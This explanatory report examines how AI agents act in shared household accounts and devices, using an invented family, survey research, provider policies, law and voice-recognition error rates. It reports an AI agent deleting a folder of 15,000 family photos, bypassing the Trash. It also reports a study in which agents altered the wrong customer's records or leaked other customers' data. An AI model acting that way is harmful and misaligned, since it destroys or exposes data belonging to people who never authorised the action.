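# AI agents acting on shared family and household accounts and devices

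## What is a shared account, and what changes when an AI agent acts in it?

A shared account is an account, plan or device that several people use or depend on. They may all use the same password, or each may sign in separately to a common plan. Examples include family mailboxes, cloud drives, streaming subscriptions, phone plans, smart-home hubs and shared tablets. Companies mostly designed these products for a single user, so households manage by sharing passwords and following unwritten rules.

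An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions in accounts and devices and also answers questions. It can read and send mail, buy things, delete files and change settings. By late 2026 families had several to choose from. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced a desktop agent that works on whatever folder the user gives it. Google opened its household agent, CC, to families that September (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*). In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family*, a mother of three describes running the calendar, chores and groceries through an app she had Meta's Muse build.

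From here on, this report uses one invented household as its example. Ana pays for the phone and cloud plans. Her husband is Ben, their daughter Mia is 15, and Ana's father Tomas is 81. The family keeps years of files in a shared cloud drive where every member can edit and delete anything. One evening Ben gets a warning that the drive is almost full, and he tells an agent to "clear space". The obvious files to delete are the largest and oldest, which nobody has opened in years, but most of them are Ana's. Ben means no harm and has not thought about whose files they are, and nothing technical prevents the agent from deleting them.

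A real case from February 2026 comes close. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and let it delete temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos she had taken over 15 years. It used the terminal, the computer's text-command window, so the photos never went to the Trash, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days. This all rests on Davidov's own account, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* files it as an allegation. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent attributed the deletion to a script that ran a delete command on a folder it had mistaken for an empty one. The error therefore involved no judgement about who owned the photos. It could just as easily have deleted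 Davidov's own pictures, but in this case his request put his wife's photos at risk.

### The kinds of sharing

What Ben can do to Ana's files depends on how the household shares. Providers differ in the details, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Kind of sharing | Everyday example | Who can see | Who can change things | Who pays | Who can remove people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One login, several people | Ana, Ben and Mia all know the password to the family mailbox | Everyone sees everything | Everyone, including the password | Usually one person, whose saved card the others can often use | Anyone who changes the password first |
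| Linked logins under one plan | Each of the four has a login in Ana's family group | Each sees their own files and whatever the others share | Each controls their own files; the organizer also sets some group controls | The account holder | The family organizer |
| One device, several users | The kitchen tablet stays signed in as Ben | Whoever picks it up sees Ben's open apps | Whoever picks it up, unless the family uses separate profiles | The owner of the signed-in account | Whoever controls the passcode |
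| Formal delegated access | Tomas makes Ana a delegate on his mailbox, and she signs in as herself | Ana sees what Tomas has granted | Ana, within the limits of the grant | Tomas | Tomas, at any time |
| Informal password lending | Tomas reads Ana his banking password so that she can pay a bill | Ana sees all that Tomas sees | Ana can do nearly all that Tomas can | Tomas | Tomas, by changing the password, unless Ana changes it first |

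The account holder, also called the plan holder on a phone or cloud plan, is the person whose name is on the contract with the provider. The family organizer is the member the provider allows to add and remove people, pay, and set controls. In this household, Ana has both roles.

People can have equal technical control over an account without feeling that they own it equally. For *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, Song, You and Lee (2021) surveyed 160 users of shared streaming accounts in South Korea and interviewed 31 people who shared 13 accounts. Anyone with the login could open the settings and the other people's profiles, with payment details as the main exception. Where one person paid for everything, users treated the account as that person's and themselves as guests. Where they split the bill, people on the same account disagreed about whether it still belonged to the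 original owner or to all of them.

### How and why households share

People share their devices more than they think. For *She'll just grab any device that's closer*, Matthews, Liao and colleagues surveyed 99 US households about their devices in the summer of 2014, had 25 people keep a 21-day diary of every instance of device sharing they noticed, and interviewed 24 of them. Participants recorded 591 instances. Phones made up 42% of a typical participant's reports, about the same as computers and well ahead of tablets. Before the diary began, the same people had listed phones as the devices they shared least.

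The researchers drew 228 stories of sharing from the interviews and sorted them into six types. Almost half were borrowing, a quick loan of whichever phone was nearest. Mutual use, such as a couple's joint bank login, made up 21%. The rest were setting up a device or account for someone (11%), accidentally getting into someone's account (9%), helping with a task (7%) and looking at a screen together (4%).

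Setup and accident deserve more attention than their small shares suggest, because both leave a person with access that nobody decided to give. In 81% of the setup stories, the helper kept full access afterwards. One woman who had set up her father's online banking kept using it to do his banking whenever he asked. In 57% of the accidental stories, the owner did not fully trust the person who got in. These percentages are based on 26 setup stories and 21 accidental ones, which are enough to show that such things happen in ordinary homes but too few to estimate reliably how often.

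The best figures on shared accounts, as opposed to shared devices, come from couples. In *Share and Share Alike?*, Park, Faklaris and colleagues (2018) surveyed 195 people, nearly all dating or married, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 84.6% shared at least one account with their partner, and the median was four. The median participant who lived with a partner shared 39% of their accounts, against 7% for those who lived apart. In relationships of less than seven months, entertainment accounts made up a larger proportion of shared accounts than in longer relationships, and financial accounts a smaller one. Asked why they shared, people mentioned running the household and its money in 85% of answers, convenience in 64% and trust in 45%. The sample was younger, poorer and better educated than the US public.

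How partners shared an account matters because an agent on the same device can use an account that is left signed in, without needing the password. Among the answers that described a method of sharing, 31% described leaving the account signed in, and only 3% described telling the partner the password.

Only 13 answers in that survey mentioned hiding an account, for reasons ranging from a secret credit card to a surprise present. People who hide accounts may not tell researchers about them, and a partner or relative can use the same open access for coercive control, a sustained pattern of domination. Snooping on shared accounts is common. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts for AI chatbots and similar tools, and interviewed 36. Participants most often shared with family members. Most of the account rules they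 described concerned privacy, chiefly not reading each other's chats, yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted breaking their own rule by reading them. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the proportion may not carry over to other groups.

Two smaller studies suggest that digital products do not match how people share at home. *Caring About Sharing* (2016) used interviews and eight-day diaries to study ten couples, and concluded that all-or-nothing access does not fit how couples share. Gruning and Lindley (2016), in *Things We Own Together*, interviewed couples and families in 13 households and found that practices central to sharing physical objects are not supported for digital ones.

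### Credential and authority

A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of access, such as a password, a code, an unlocked phone, or an access token. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues so that software can act for a user without the password. Authority is the right to have an action done. A person can have either without the other. Ben's credential for the family drive lets him delete Ana's videos, but Ana never gave him the right to. Tomas keeps full authority over his bank account even if he forgets the password. Ana has that password written down, but she may have authority only to pay his gas bill.

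An agent's access starts with a credential. When Ben connects the agent to the drive, the provider issues a token that carries his permissions. From then on, the provider's servers check the token and carry out the agent's commands, but no one checks at any stage whether Ana agreed.

The token gives the agent access to the account, but not Ben's knowledge of his family. Ben knows that the folder of scanned letters is Ana's and that she would be furious to lose it. The agent has only file names, sizes, dates and perhaps the name of the login that uploaded each file, and even the login can mislead. Matthews and colleagues describe a girl who used her mother's old iPhone, which still had the mother's Apple account on it, so the girl's photos appeared in her mother's photo stream. An agent that relied on the uploading account would have attributed those photos to the mother.

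A shared login is probably enough permission for an agent to add milk to a shopping list. Spouses who leave their accounts open to each other do so partly out of trust, and an agent that needed the other spouse's approval before changing a shared list would be useless. But the login is weak evidence of permission to delete things or read private material, because people who share it can hold opposite views of what it allows. Song and colleagues interviewed a married couple who shared a chatbot account. One thought it was fine to look at the other's chats, and the other insisted on privacy even between spouses. One account owner in the study claimed the right to delete anything because they paid for the account, while other participants said the rule was that nobody deletes another person's work without permission. Many of these rules existed only in one person's head, so an agent could not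 have looked them up, and quite often the other people on the account could not have stated them either.

A principal is a person whose instructions an agent gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts. A co-user is anyone else with a real interest in the shared account, whether or not they are giving the agent instructions. When Ben asks for more space, he is the principal and Ana is a co-user, even though she holds the account and pays for the drive. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between an AI system's primary user and non-primary users, who are less aware of the system and have less access to it and control over it. Its example is a person who receives an email without knowing that an AI wrote it. Ana, by contrast, may have more control over the account than Ben does and still not know that an agent is acting in it.

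### What an agent changes

Ben could use the shared login to delete Ana's files by hand. An agent using that login behaves differently from a person, in ways that disrupt the habits households rely on.

An agent can read everything in a shared drive at once, whereas a person who opens it looks for one thing and notices a few others. In a guide to sorting files with Cowork, Anthropic describes the agent scanning the whole desktop and categorising each file. In one example, it sorts more than 180 scattered items into five folders. To decide what counts as clutter in the family drive, an agent may go through Ana's medical letters and Mia's diary along with the old installers. That need not hurt anyone if Ben sees nothing from the letters or the diary, but the agent will still have searched everyone's papers to handle a request about storage space.

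An AI agent also acts fast and in bulk. Someone clearing a drive by hand sees thumbnails, gets bored and stops to ask about the wedding folder. Davidov's agent removed 15 years of pictures with a single command. He noticed in time, but if a drive keeps deleted files for 30 days and Ana doesn't look for her videos until Christmas, she will be too late to restore them. An agent could do better than Ben, since it can list every file for Ana's approval before deleting any and won't tire of the job, but someone has to build or instruct it to work that way.

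An agent can also remember what it learns about a household. The Tom's Guide reviewer found it convenient that she had to describe her household to Muse only once, and Digital Trends' *Google's new AI agent wants to take the stress out* reports that CC's shared memory distinguishes household facts from details about individuals. Without a separation like this, an agent can reveal what it learned while working for Ben when Mia asks it something. Matthews and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in 2014. A father gave his son a tablet that was still signed in to the father's work account, and the boy's YouTube viewing showed up on all the father's devices.

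Households have long relied on watching people use what they borrow. In 40% of the borrowing stories that Matthews and colleagues collected, the owner typed in the passcode and then supervised the borrower. But an agent can start a task at three in the morning, when nobody is present to supervise it, and Ana cannot object to a task she does not know is running.

Finally, people who share an account may not be able to tell which actions were an agent's. Couples had a similar problem before agents. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Just Purchase a Butt Head on Amazon?*, had 14 people in couples keep a diary of account sharing for 30 days. One woman bought an odd item without telling her partner. When the confirmation reached his email, he asked whether she had bought it, because it looked like it might be a hack. The researchers warned that such confusion can hide real security threats.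 An agent on a shared login is one more possible source of every purchase, message and deletion. Some designs avoid this by giving the agent its own account, as Google does with CC, which has a verified account, according to Lilly (2026) in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*. But if Ben's agent deletes Ana's videos through the family's shared login, the activity log will show her only that the family account deleted them.

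## What authority does the plan holder or family organizer have?

An agent that Ana connects to her accounts can use whatever powers the provider gives someone in her role. Those powers mostly concern money and membership. On most services they don't include access to what other adults write, store or send, but the person who pays for a phone plan can also see whom everyone else on it calls.

### What providers let the organizer do

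According to Apple's *Manage Family Sharing*, one adult, the organizer, invites and removes members and can disband the group. Google calls the same role the family manager. Microsoft allows a family several organizers, while Amazon allows one, who can add one other adult as well as children and teenagers. At Verizon, a large US phone carrier, each plan has a single Account Owner, who can appoint Account Managers.

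The table covers powers over other adults, except where it mentions children. "None listed" means the provider describes no such power in its help pages on these roles.

| Power | Apple | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove members | Organizer | Family manager | Any organizer | Organizer | Owner adds and cancels lines |
| Pay and approve purchases | Pays if purchase sharing is on; can require approval for children | Answers for purchases on the family payment method; can require approval for under-18s on Google Play | Adds money, sets permissions, sees spending | Shares a card with the other adult | Pays every line's charges |
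| See location | Each member decides | None listed | None listed | Can find a misplaced Amazon device | None listed |
| See content | Shared albums and calendars | Only with the member's permission | Searches in the Edge browser, if reporting is on | Shared digital library | Not the text of messages |
| See call or usage records | Storage each member uses | None listed | Screen time and app use, if reporting is on | Orders, unless the buyer hides them | Numbers, dates and times for every line |
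| Reset a member's password | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed, but controls the account PIN |
| Close the account | Can disband the group | Can delete the group; adults keep their accounts | Can remove everyone and delete the group | Can stop sharing benefits | Can cancel any line |

Most of these roles combine paying with running the group, but different people can do each. Google lets any adult in the family buy and manage the shared storage plan, even if someone else is the family manager. T-Mobile's *Billing Responsible Party and authorized users* describes one role for the person who signs the contract and owes the money, and another for a Primary Account Holder, who can set permissions for other lines. So an agent that finds Ana's card on a bill cannot conclude that she runs the account.

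Family members can share a storage plan without sharing their files. Apple shows all members how much space each of them uses but keeps their files private. Google's *Start or stop sharing with your family* likewise says that other family members cannot open a member's files without permission. If Ana and Ben have separate logins on Apple's plan, Ana's agent could see that Ben is using half the storage, but it could not open his private files to see why.

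Purchases and browsing get less protection. Members of an Amazon family in the US can see each other's new orders unless the buyer marks an order private or turns sharing off. In Canada, Amazon says each adult keeps their own order history, so an agent would need to know which country's rules apply before assuming that Ana may see what Ben bought. Microsoft's organizers can see the searches and app use of any member whose activity reporting is on. If a grown child wants the reporting to end, Microsoft has an organizer switch it off. Powers over children are wider everywhere. Verizon's *View Activity*, for instance, shows a guardian a child's calls, texts, web use and apps.

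All these limits depend on people having their own logins. Amazon's *What are Shopping Profiles?* warns that people who share one account can all see its saved cards, addresses and orders, and that separate profiles add no privacy. The account holder remains responsible for everything done in the account.

### Does paying give enough authority?

One view is that Ana's agent may do whatever the provider allows her to do, because she signed the contract and owes the money, and the company decided what someone in her position can see and change. On this view, an agent that refused would waste her time without protecting anyone, since she could do the same thing herself. This argument is sound for paying a bill or adding storage.

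Paying for storage does not make Ana the owner of what other people keep there. Providers accept this, which is why the organizer cannot open Ben's files. An agent that stays within Ana's role will therefore respect his privacy, but only while it uses her own login. Her role as organizer does not authorize the agent to read Ben's mail through a session he left open on the kitchen tablet.

Someone can also become the organizer just by doing the setup. Google creates a family group automatically when someone sets up a child's account or a shared Play library, and that person becomes the manager. Ana may run the family group because she set up Mia's first tablet. On some services, a member who objects can leave. Apple lets anyone over 13 leave at any time, but a Microsoft member who is not an organizer has to ask an organizer to remove them. A person who leaves a Google family may have to wait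 up to 12 months to join another, and Amazon also imposes a 12-month wait. Leaving usually means losing shared storage and subscriptions too, so Ben's decision to stay is weak evidence that he agrees to everything Ana can do.

Ben may not know what Ana can do on the account. Talk Android's *That Alarming T-Mobile Message Was Really About Access Info* reports that customers who thought they had removed someone from their account discovered that the person still had limited online access. This is one news item about one confusing text message, but those customers were in charge of their accounts, and an ordinary member has less reason to study the settings. The carrier would answer that its terms are public, and Verizon applies its customer agreement to anyone the owner authorises to use the service, whether or not they have read it. That may bind Ben in his dealings with Verizon, but it does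 not show that he agreed to let Ana's agent go through his calls.

Ana's role therefore gives an agent good grounds to act on the plan itself, such as its price or size. Those grounds weaken the more an action affects someone else.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs how one person acts on behalf of another. Under the standard US definition, quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a principal agrees that an agent will act for them and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. Software cannot agree in this sense, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under the common law. Agency law still matters in a household because its members can be each other's agents, and they often use AI tools when acting for one another.

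Actual authority is what the principal has allowed, judged by what the agent could reasonably understand from the principal's words and conduct. If Tomas has asked Ana to pay his gas bill, she has actual authority to do that, but not to move his savings.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that someone is acting for the principal. Suppose Tomas has let Ana deal with the gas company for years. He then tells her in private to stop, but she agrees to a new tariff anyway. The company may be able to hold Tomas to the tariff, but Ana has still gone against his wishes. Marriage alone does not make one spouse the other's agent, though years of letting a spouse handle the bills may create apparent authority.

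An AI agent can easily confuse what Ana's login can do with what Ben has allowed, because Verizon's website will accept a command from her login whether or not he has allowed it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an organisation contacted by a customer's AI agent does not know whether the customer authorised it, how far the authority goes, or whether it is the same agent the customer set up. It proposes a credential that carries the limits of the customer's permission, so that the organisation can check them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar verifiable chain of authority, partly so that companies need not rely on appearances. Either scheme could show Verizon that Ana sent the agent, but not that Ben had agreed, because the credential records only the permission of the person who issued it.

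### When an agent's purchase binds the user

In the US, the main law on automated purchases is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that 49 states have adopted. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that the law defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. This definition fits today's AI agents well. Under Maine's version of the law, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. If Ana's agent accepts a new phone plan while she is asleep, she cannot escape the contract merely because she never read it. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms are.

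The Act also attributes an electronic record, such as an online order, to a person if it was that person's act. A seller can prove this in any way, including by showing how well its security checks work. A shared login makes such proof unreliable. If Ben's agent orders a television through Ana's shopping account, the login points to Ana although Ben gave the instruction. Company terms often make her pay anyway. Amazon holds the account holder responsible, and Verizon requires the account owner to pay charges run up by any user of a device on the account.

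Federal credit-card law caps Ana's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But a purchase does not count as unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. A husband who has used the card for years with his wife's knowledge may well have such authority.

Mistakes are a separate problem. If Ana and a retailer have agreed on a spending limit for her agent and the retailer fails to apply it, the Act could let her reverse the purchase, according to Consumer Reports. Without such an agreement, she mostly has to rely on returns and chargebacks, in which her bank reverses a card payment. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that these existing protections already cope well with agents that exceed their authority, because sellers, banks and AI companies all lose from bad orders. This is plausible for televisions, but the protections don't help when Ana has already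 read a private record. Buyers in the UK and the EU have more protection, since they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

How the agent signs in may also affect who is liable. Consumer Reports distinguishes an agent that uses the customer's own login from one that a company runs under its own identity. In the second case, the company could be the customer's legal agent, with a duty to act competently. When the agent uses Ana's password, it may be unclear whether she, the AI company or the seller should be liable for a mistake.

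### Reading a relative's messages

Being married to someone, or paying for their phone, does not give a person the right to open their email account. Neither of the two most relevant US federal laws has an exception for spouses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits getting information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. The Stored Communications Act prohibits getting into a communications service without authorisation and obtaining messages held there in "electronic storage".

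Courts have disagreed about whether "electronic storage" under the Stored Communications Act includes email the owner has already opened. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a woman got into the Yahoo account of her mother-in-law's husband by guessing the answers to his security questions, then read his emails about an affair. South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that the opened emails were not in electronic storage, so the Act did not cover them. A federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Hately v. Watts* (2019). David Watts had read Patrick Hately's webmail using a password he got from Hately's former partner, and he said he had looked only at messages that had already been opened. The court held that the Act protected those messages too. Even under the South Carolina ruling, guessing a relative's password may violate other federal or state laws.

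Authority is harder to judge when someone once shared a password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to reach. It is uncertain how the Act would apply if Ben gave Ana his email password to find a flight booking and she also read his messages to his sister. Her position is much weaker if he never gave her the password, or if he told her to stop using it. Using an agent does not improve her position, because she still ordered the search. With a family mailbox, everyone has permission to open it, so the dispute is usually over what they may do once inside.

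The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to any program or data on a computer, so English and Scottish courts do not have to decide whether an opened email is in electronic storage. EU law requires member states to criminalise illegal access at least where someone breaks through a security measure and the case is not minor. Guessing a password fits that description better than picking up an unlocked tablet. National laws may go further than the EU requires.

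European data protection law mostly does not cover what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so Ben would usually have little claim under it against Ana. This exemption does not apply to the company that supplies her agent.

### Ana's three requests

Suppose Ana's plan is with Verizon and she is the Account Owner. She asks her agent to get Ben's call records, switch to a cheaper plan, and suspend Ben's line. Her login may be enough to attempt all three, but her authority differs in each case.

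**Ben's call records.** Verizon gives the owner access to the records of every line. According to Verizon, the logs list the numbers, dates and times of calls and texts for the past 90 days, and the most frequent contacts, but not the contents of texts. If Ben were an Account Manager, he could probably look up Ana's calls too, since Verizon's *Update Account Managers* says managers can do nearly everything the owner can. Fetching the log would therefore not normally be unauthorised access under US law. Ben may still not know that Ana can see it, and a list of numbers can reveal a doctor, a lawyer or a friend he has not mentioned. An agent could also look up every number in seconds, which few people would do by hand.

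Ana's reason for asking determines how much information she needs. If she wants to know why the bill went up, the agent can give her the charges and data totals for each line without the phone numbers. If she wants to know whom Ben has been calling, her only basis for the request is that she owns the account, and the agent should not treat that as Ben's consent.

EU law requires member states to balance the subscriber's right to an itemised bill against the privacy of the people who use the phone. Germany allows an itemised record for a household connection only if the subscriber declares in writing that they have told the other people in the household who use the connection about the record.

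Ana has the authority to switch the family to a cheaper plan, because Verizon lets the owner change calling plans. The agent can compare prices using each line's totals, without opening anyone's call log. It should show Ana the terms before accepting them, since she will probably be bound by them. The others need to hear about the change if it affects them, for instance if Ben is about to lose roaming just before a work trip. They cannot veto what Ana spends, but sending them a short message beforehand takes her almost no effort.

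**Suspending Ben's line.** Verizon offers suspension when a device is lost or stolen, or when the customer or a family member is deployed by the military. If Ben has left his phone on a train and asks Ana to block it, the agent should suspend the line quickly. If they have had an argument and the phone is in his pocket, Ana has no valid ground for suspending the line. An agent that selected "lost or stolen" anyway would be making a false report on her behalf.

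Ben could also lose his phone number permanently. A suspended line cannot make or receive calls on Verizon's network. If a line is suspended as lost or stolen and nobody reconnects it within 30 days, Verizon cancels it. Ben would then stop receiving any bank login codes sent to that number.

Ana can cancel Ben's line without giving any of these reasons, although that is the more drastic step. Verizon warns that a disconnected number may be impossible to recover. Its agreement gives no rights in a number except the customer's right to move it to another carrier, and Ana is the customer, even if Ben has used the number for 20 years. US law gives abuse survivors a separate right to have their line removed from an abuser's plan. In an ordinary household, Ana is free to stop paying for her husband's phone, but her agent should propose moving the number to a plan in Ben's name and give him time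 to do that before cancelling the line.

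## How can an agent tell which household member is asking?

Ana is allowed to change the family's phone plan and Mia isn't, but if Mia types the request on Ana's unlocked phone, the agent receives it through Ana's login. The agent can look for other clues to who is asking, most of which work well for detecting strangers but much less well for telling household members apart.

### Clues behind a shared login

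The profile selected on the screen is the weakest clue to who is asking. Anyone can tap "Ana", and people often keep using whichever profile the last person left open.

When Ana is at the office, a request from her phone is decent evidence that she is the one asking. At home it is poor evidence, because family members borrow the nearest phone and often know each other's passcodes. A request from a tablet kept in the kitchen gives almost no clue to who made it.

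Face or fingerprint unlock is the strongest everyday proof of identity. The phone compares a scan with a stored template and sends the result to any app that requested the check. Family resemblance hardly affects fingerprint matching. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) reviews earlier tests on identical twins, in which a fingerprint tool lost only a little accuracy and iris recognition lost none. The weak point is the passcode, which phones generally accept when a scan fails, so Ben can pass the check as Ana if he knows her code. Ana might also unlock the phone and hand it to him.

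An agent might also notice how someone types, which words they use and when they use the account. These patterns can show that a request is unusual for the account, but they are weak evidence of who made it. If four people have shared one login for years, an agent whose memory doesn't separate their habits has no sample of any one person's typing to compare with.

Finally, an agent can ask people who they are. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, Siri on these speakers may ask who is speaking and accept a name as the answer. That is good enough for choosing music if everyone answers honestly. Security questions are little better, since relatives tend to know the answers.

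Combining clues helps only if they fail for different reasons. Checking for both Ana's phone and her passcode doesn't help an agent tell her from Ben, because Ben has both when he borrows her phone.

### How home assistants recognise a voice

*Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Amazon's Alexa group, describes the usual way to identify a household member by voice. Each member first records a few phrases. Software converts each recording into a list of numbers that captures how the voice sounds, then averages that member's lists into a voice profile. When someone makes a request, the software converts it the same way and finds the closest profile in the household. If the match scores above a preset threshold, the assistant treats the speaker as that person, and otherwise as a guest.

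Device makers differ in what they let a guest do. A HomePod recognises up to six people. Anyone else can play music from the primary user's account, set timers and ask for the weather. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, a guest who asks for a song gets it from the music service of the first person who set up voice recognition. On Google Assistant devices, someone whose voice isn't matched gets no personal results, such as calendar entries, but Google warns that a person who sounds like the owner might get them and might even be able to send an email. If nobody has enrolled a voice and the person who set up the device allowed personal results, anyone in the room can get them.

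Each request to an app on Alexa carries an identifier for the account and, if Alexa recognises the voice, another for the person, according to Amazon's guide for outside developers, *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*. In Amazon's example, Mary is visiting John and Jane and asks their speaker to book a ride. Alexa doesn't recognise her, so the app books the ride on John's account. If poor sound kept Alexa from recognising Jane, her ride would go on John's account too. Amazon tells developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and that they can't rely on personalization when they need to know who someone is.

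Families can limit Alexa voice orders to members whose voices Alexa recognises, using the setting described in Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. The limit doesn't cover Kindle books, Prime Video or Amazon Pay.

All three companies therefore let an unrecognised person use somebody's account for at least some requests. This does little harm when the person asks for a song, but an agent with the same default would give any visitor the same control over mail and money as the account holder.

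### How often recognition goes wrong

*Novel Hybrid DNN Approaches for Speaker Verification* (2021) defines two kinds of error a voice system can make. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts someone posing as Ana, and a false rejection when it rejects the real Ana. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

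Tan and colleagues simulated households using two-second clips of recorded speech. The standard method had an equal error rate of 2.66% with two randomly chosen speakers and 7.87% with seven speakers who sounded alike. Makers can do a good deal to reduce such errors, since adapting the scoring to each household cut the 7.87% rate to 2.89%.

Adding members to a household makes it harder for a voice recognition system to reject guests, because a visitor's voice has more profiles it might match. *HyVox* (2026) tested a low-power recognition system on households of up to 20. A matching threshold chosen for two members accepted 32.1% of guests as members when the household had 20. Few homes are that big, but a maker that uses one threshold for every home will protect large families less than small ones.

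Relatives are harder to tell apart by voice than strangers. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) compared voices in recordings of celebrities and their families. Their best system had an equal error rate of 5.26% when the other speaker was unrelated and 9.83% when the two were related. Same-sex siblings were easier to confuse than a brother and a sister. In Ana's home, an agent is probably most likely to confuse her with Mia, though their age difference may make them easier to tell apart.

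Children's voices cause the most errors. For *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested systems on children reading from scripts and on adults:

| System | Kindergarten | Grade 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 30.65% | 6.15% | 0.80% |
| Retrained on children | 8.90% | 3.20% | 7.01% |
| Combined | 8.90% | 4.00% | 1.89% |

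These are equal error rates. At 15, Mia is close to the grade 10 column, so even a system trained on adults might recognize her fairly well, but her voice profile will become less reliable as she grows. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep recognition accurate as children grow. Their methods cut the error rate by 19.4% when the recordings were a year apart, but by only 6.1% when they were three years apart, so a profile Mia recorded at 12 needs replacing.

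An agent could guess whether the speaker is a child without recognizing who is speaking. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of 278 children under 13 to language models that accept audio. The models judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of recording. One model was wrong in 6.1% of its answers on noisy clips, but over 27 attempts per child it judged 67.9% of the children to be over 13 at least once. When a software fault garbled the audio, the model still gave confident answers, putting children aged 5 to 10 at 37 on average. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current, and none of the speakers was a teenager.

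### What an error rate means in one home

How often an agent obeys the wrong person also depends on how often the wrong person asks. Suppose, with invented rates, that a system accepts Ana 95% of the time and accepts another member posing as her 5% of the time. Suppose also that someone else makes 2% of the requests made as Ana on her own phone and 30% of those on the kitchen tablet.

| Out of 1,000 requests made as Ana | Her phone | Kitchen tablet |
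|---|---|---|
| Come from someone else | 20 | 300 |
| Of those, the system accepts | 1 | 15 |
| Come from Ana | 980 | 700 |
| Of those, the system accepts | 931 | 665 |
| Share of accepted requests that are wrong | 1 in 932, about 0.1% | 15 in 680, about 2.2% |

With the same system, an accepted request is about 20 times as likely to be wrong on the tablet. If the other person is always Mia, and she sounds enough like her mother to pass 20% of the time, about 8.3% of accepted requests come from her. That error rate is tolerable for playlists but far too high for bank transfers.

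The system also wrongly rejects Ana 49 times in 1,000 on her phone, and a family that finds this annoying may switch the check off.

### When the agent opens the wrong person's record

An agent that knows who is asking can still act on someone else's records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated online shop, where agents found customers by name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the first to 87 tasks, then tested 13 AI models on them, with another model playing the customer. The shop's original search tool returned only the first match and gave no sign that there was another.

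When the wrong customer came first in the search, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, made the same mistake in 11 and 7 of 40 conversations, respectively. Instructing the 13 agents to do only what the user had authorised barely helped, reducing wrong-account changes from 262 to 240 in 1,131 conversations.

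Changing the search tool worked much better. These figures are for simulated customers who knew their own street address, and they average the runs in which the wrong customer came first and second:

| What the search returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
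| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer gave a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The agents completed 66.0% of tasks when only one customer had that name, so the street check did not reduce task completion. Partly hiding the street had a drawback that isn't in the table. In nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could happen, the agent named the other customer's street while asking which address was right.

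Other tests in the study suggest that newer models are careful when they see a sign that information is missing. When search results listed one flight reservation but gave a total of two, 36 earlier models went ahead with the action, such as cancelling the flight, in 54% of runs. The newest models looked up the second reservation and never went ahead. When the results gave no sign of a second reservation, the newest models went ahead in at least 93% of runs.

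The one-in-four figure doesn't apply to homes, because the researchers created the clash on purpose and the original shop data had none. But such clashes may be more common in families. If Ana and Ben share a surname and postcode, a clinic's booking tool that searches by those details could return his appointment when she asks to cancel hers. The tool should list every match or ask for a detail that distinguishes them.

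The street check wouldn't tell family members apart, since they all live on the same street. A date of birth would separate Ana's record from Ben's, but it wouldn't prove who is asking, because Ben knows Ana's date of birth. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of check lets in anyone who knows the detail, and that a real service needs authentication as well.

### Matching the check to the harm

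How sure an agent needs to be about who is asking depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It should turn on the kitchen light, set a timer or add milk to the shopping list without trying to identify anyone. A household member's calendar is more sensitive. A voice match may be enough if that person has agreed to its use, but the agent could also send the answer to their phone, and then it matters less who asked.

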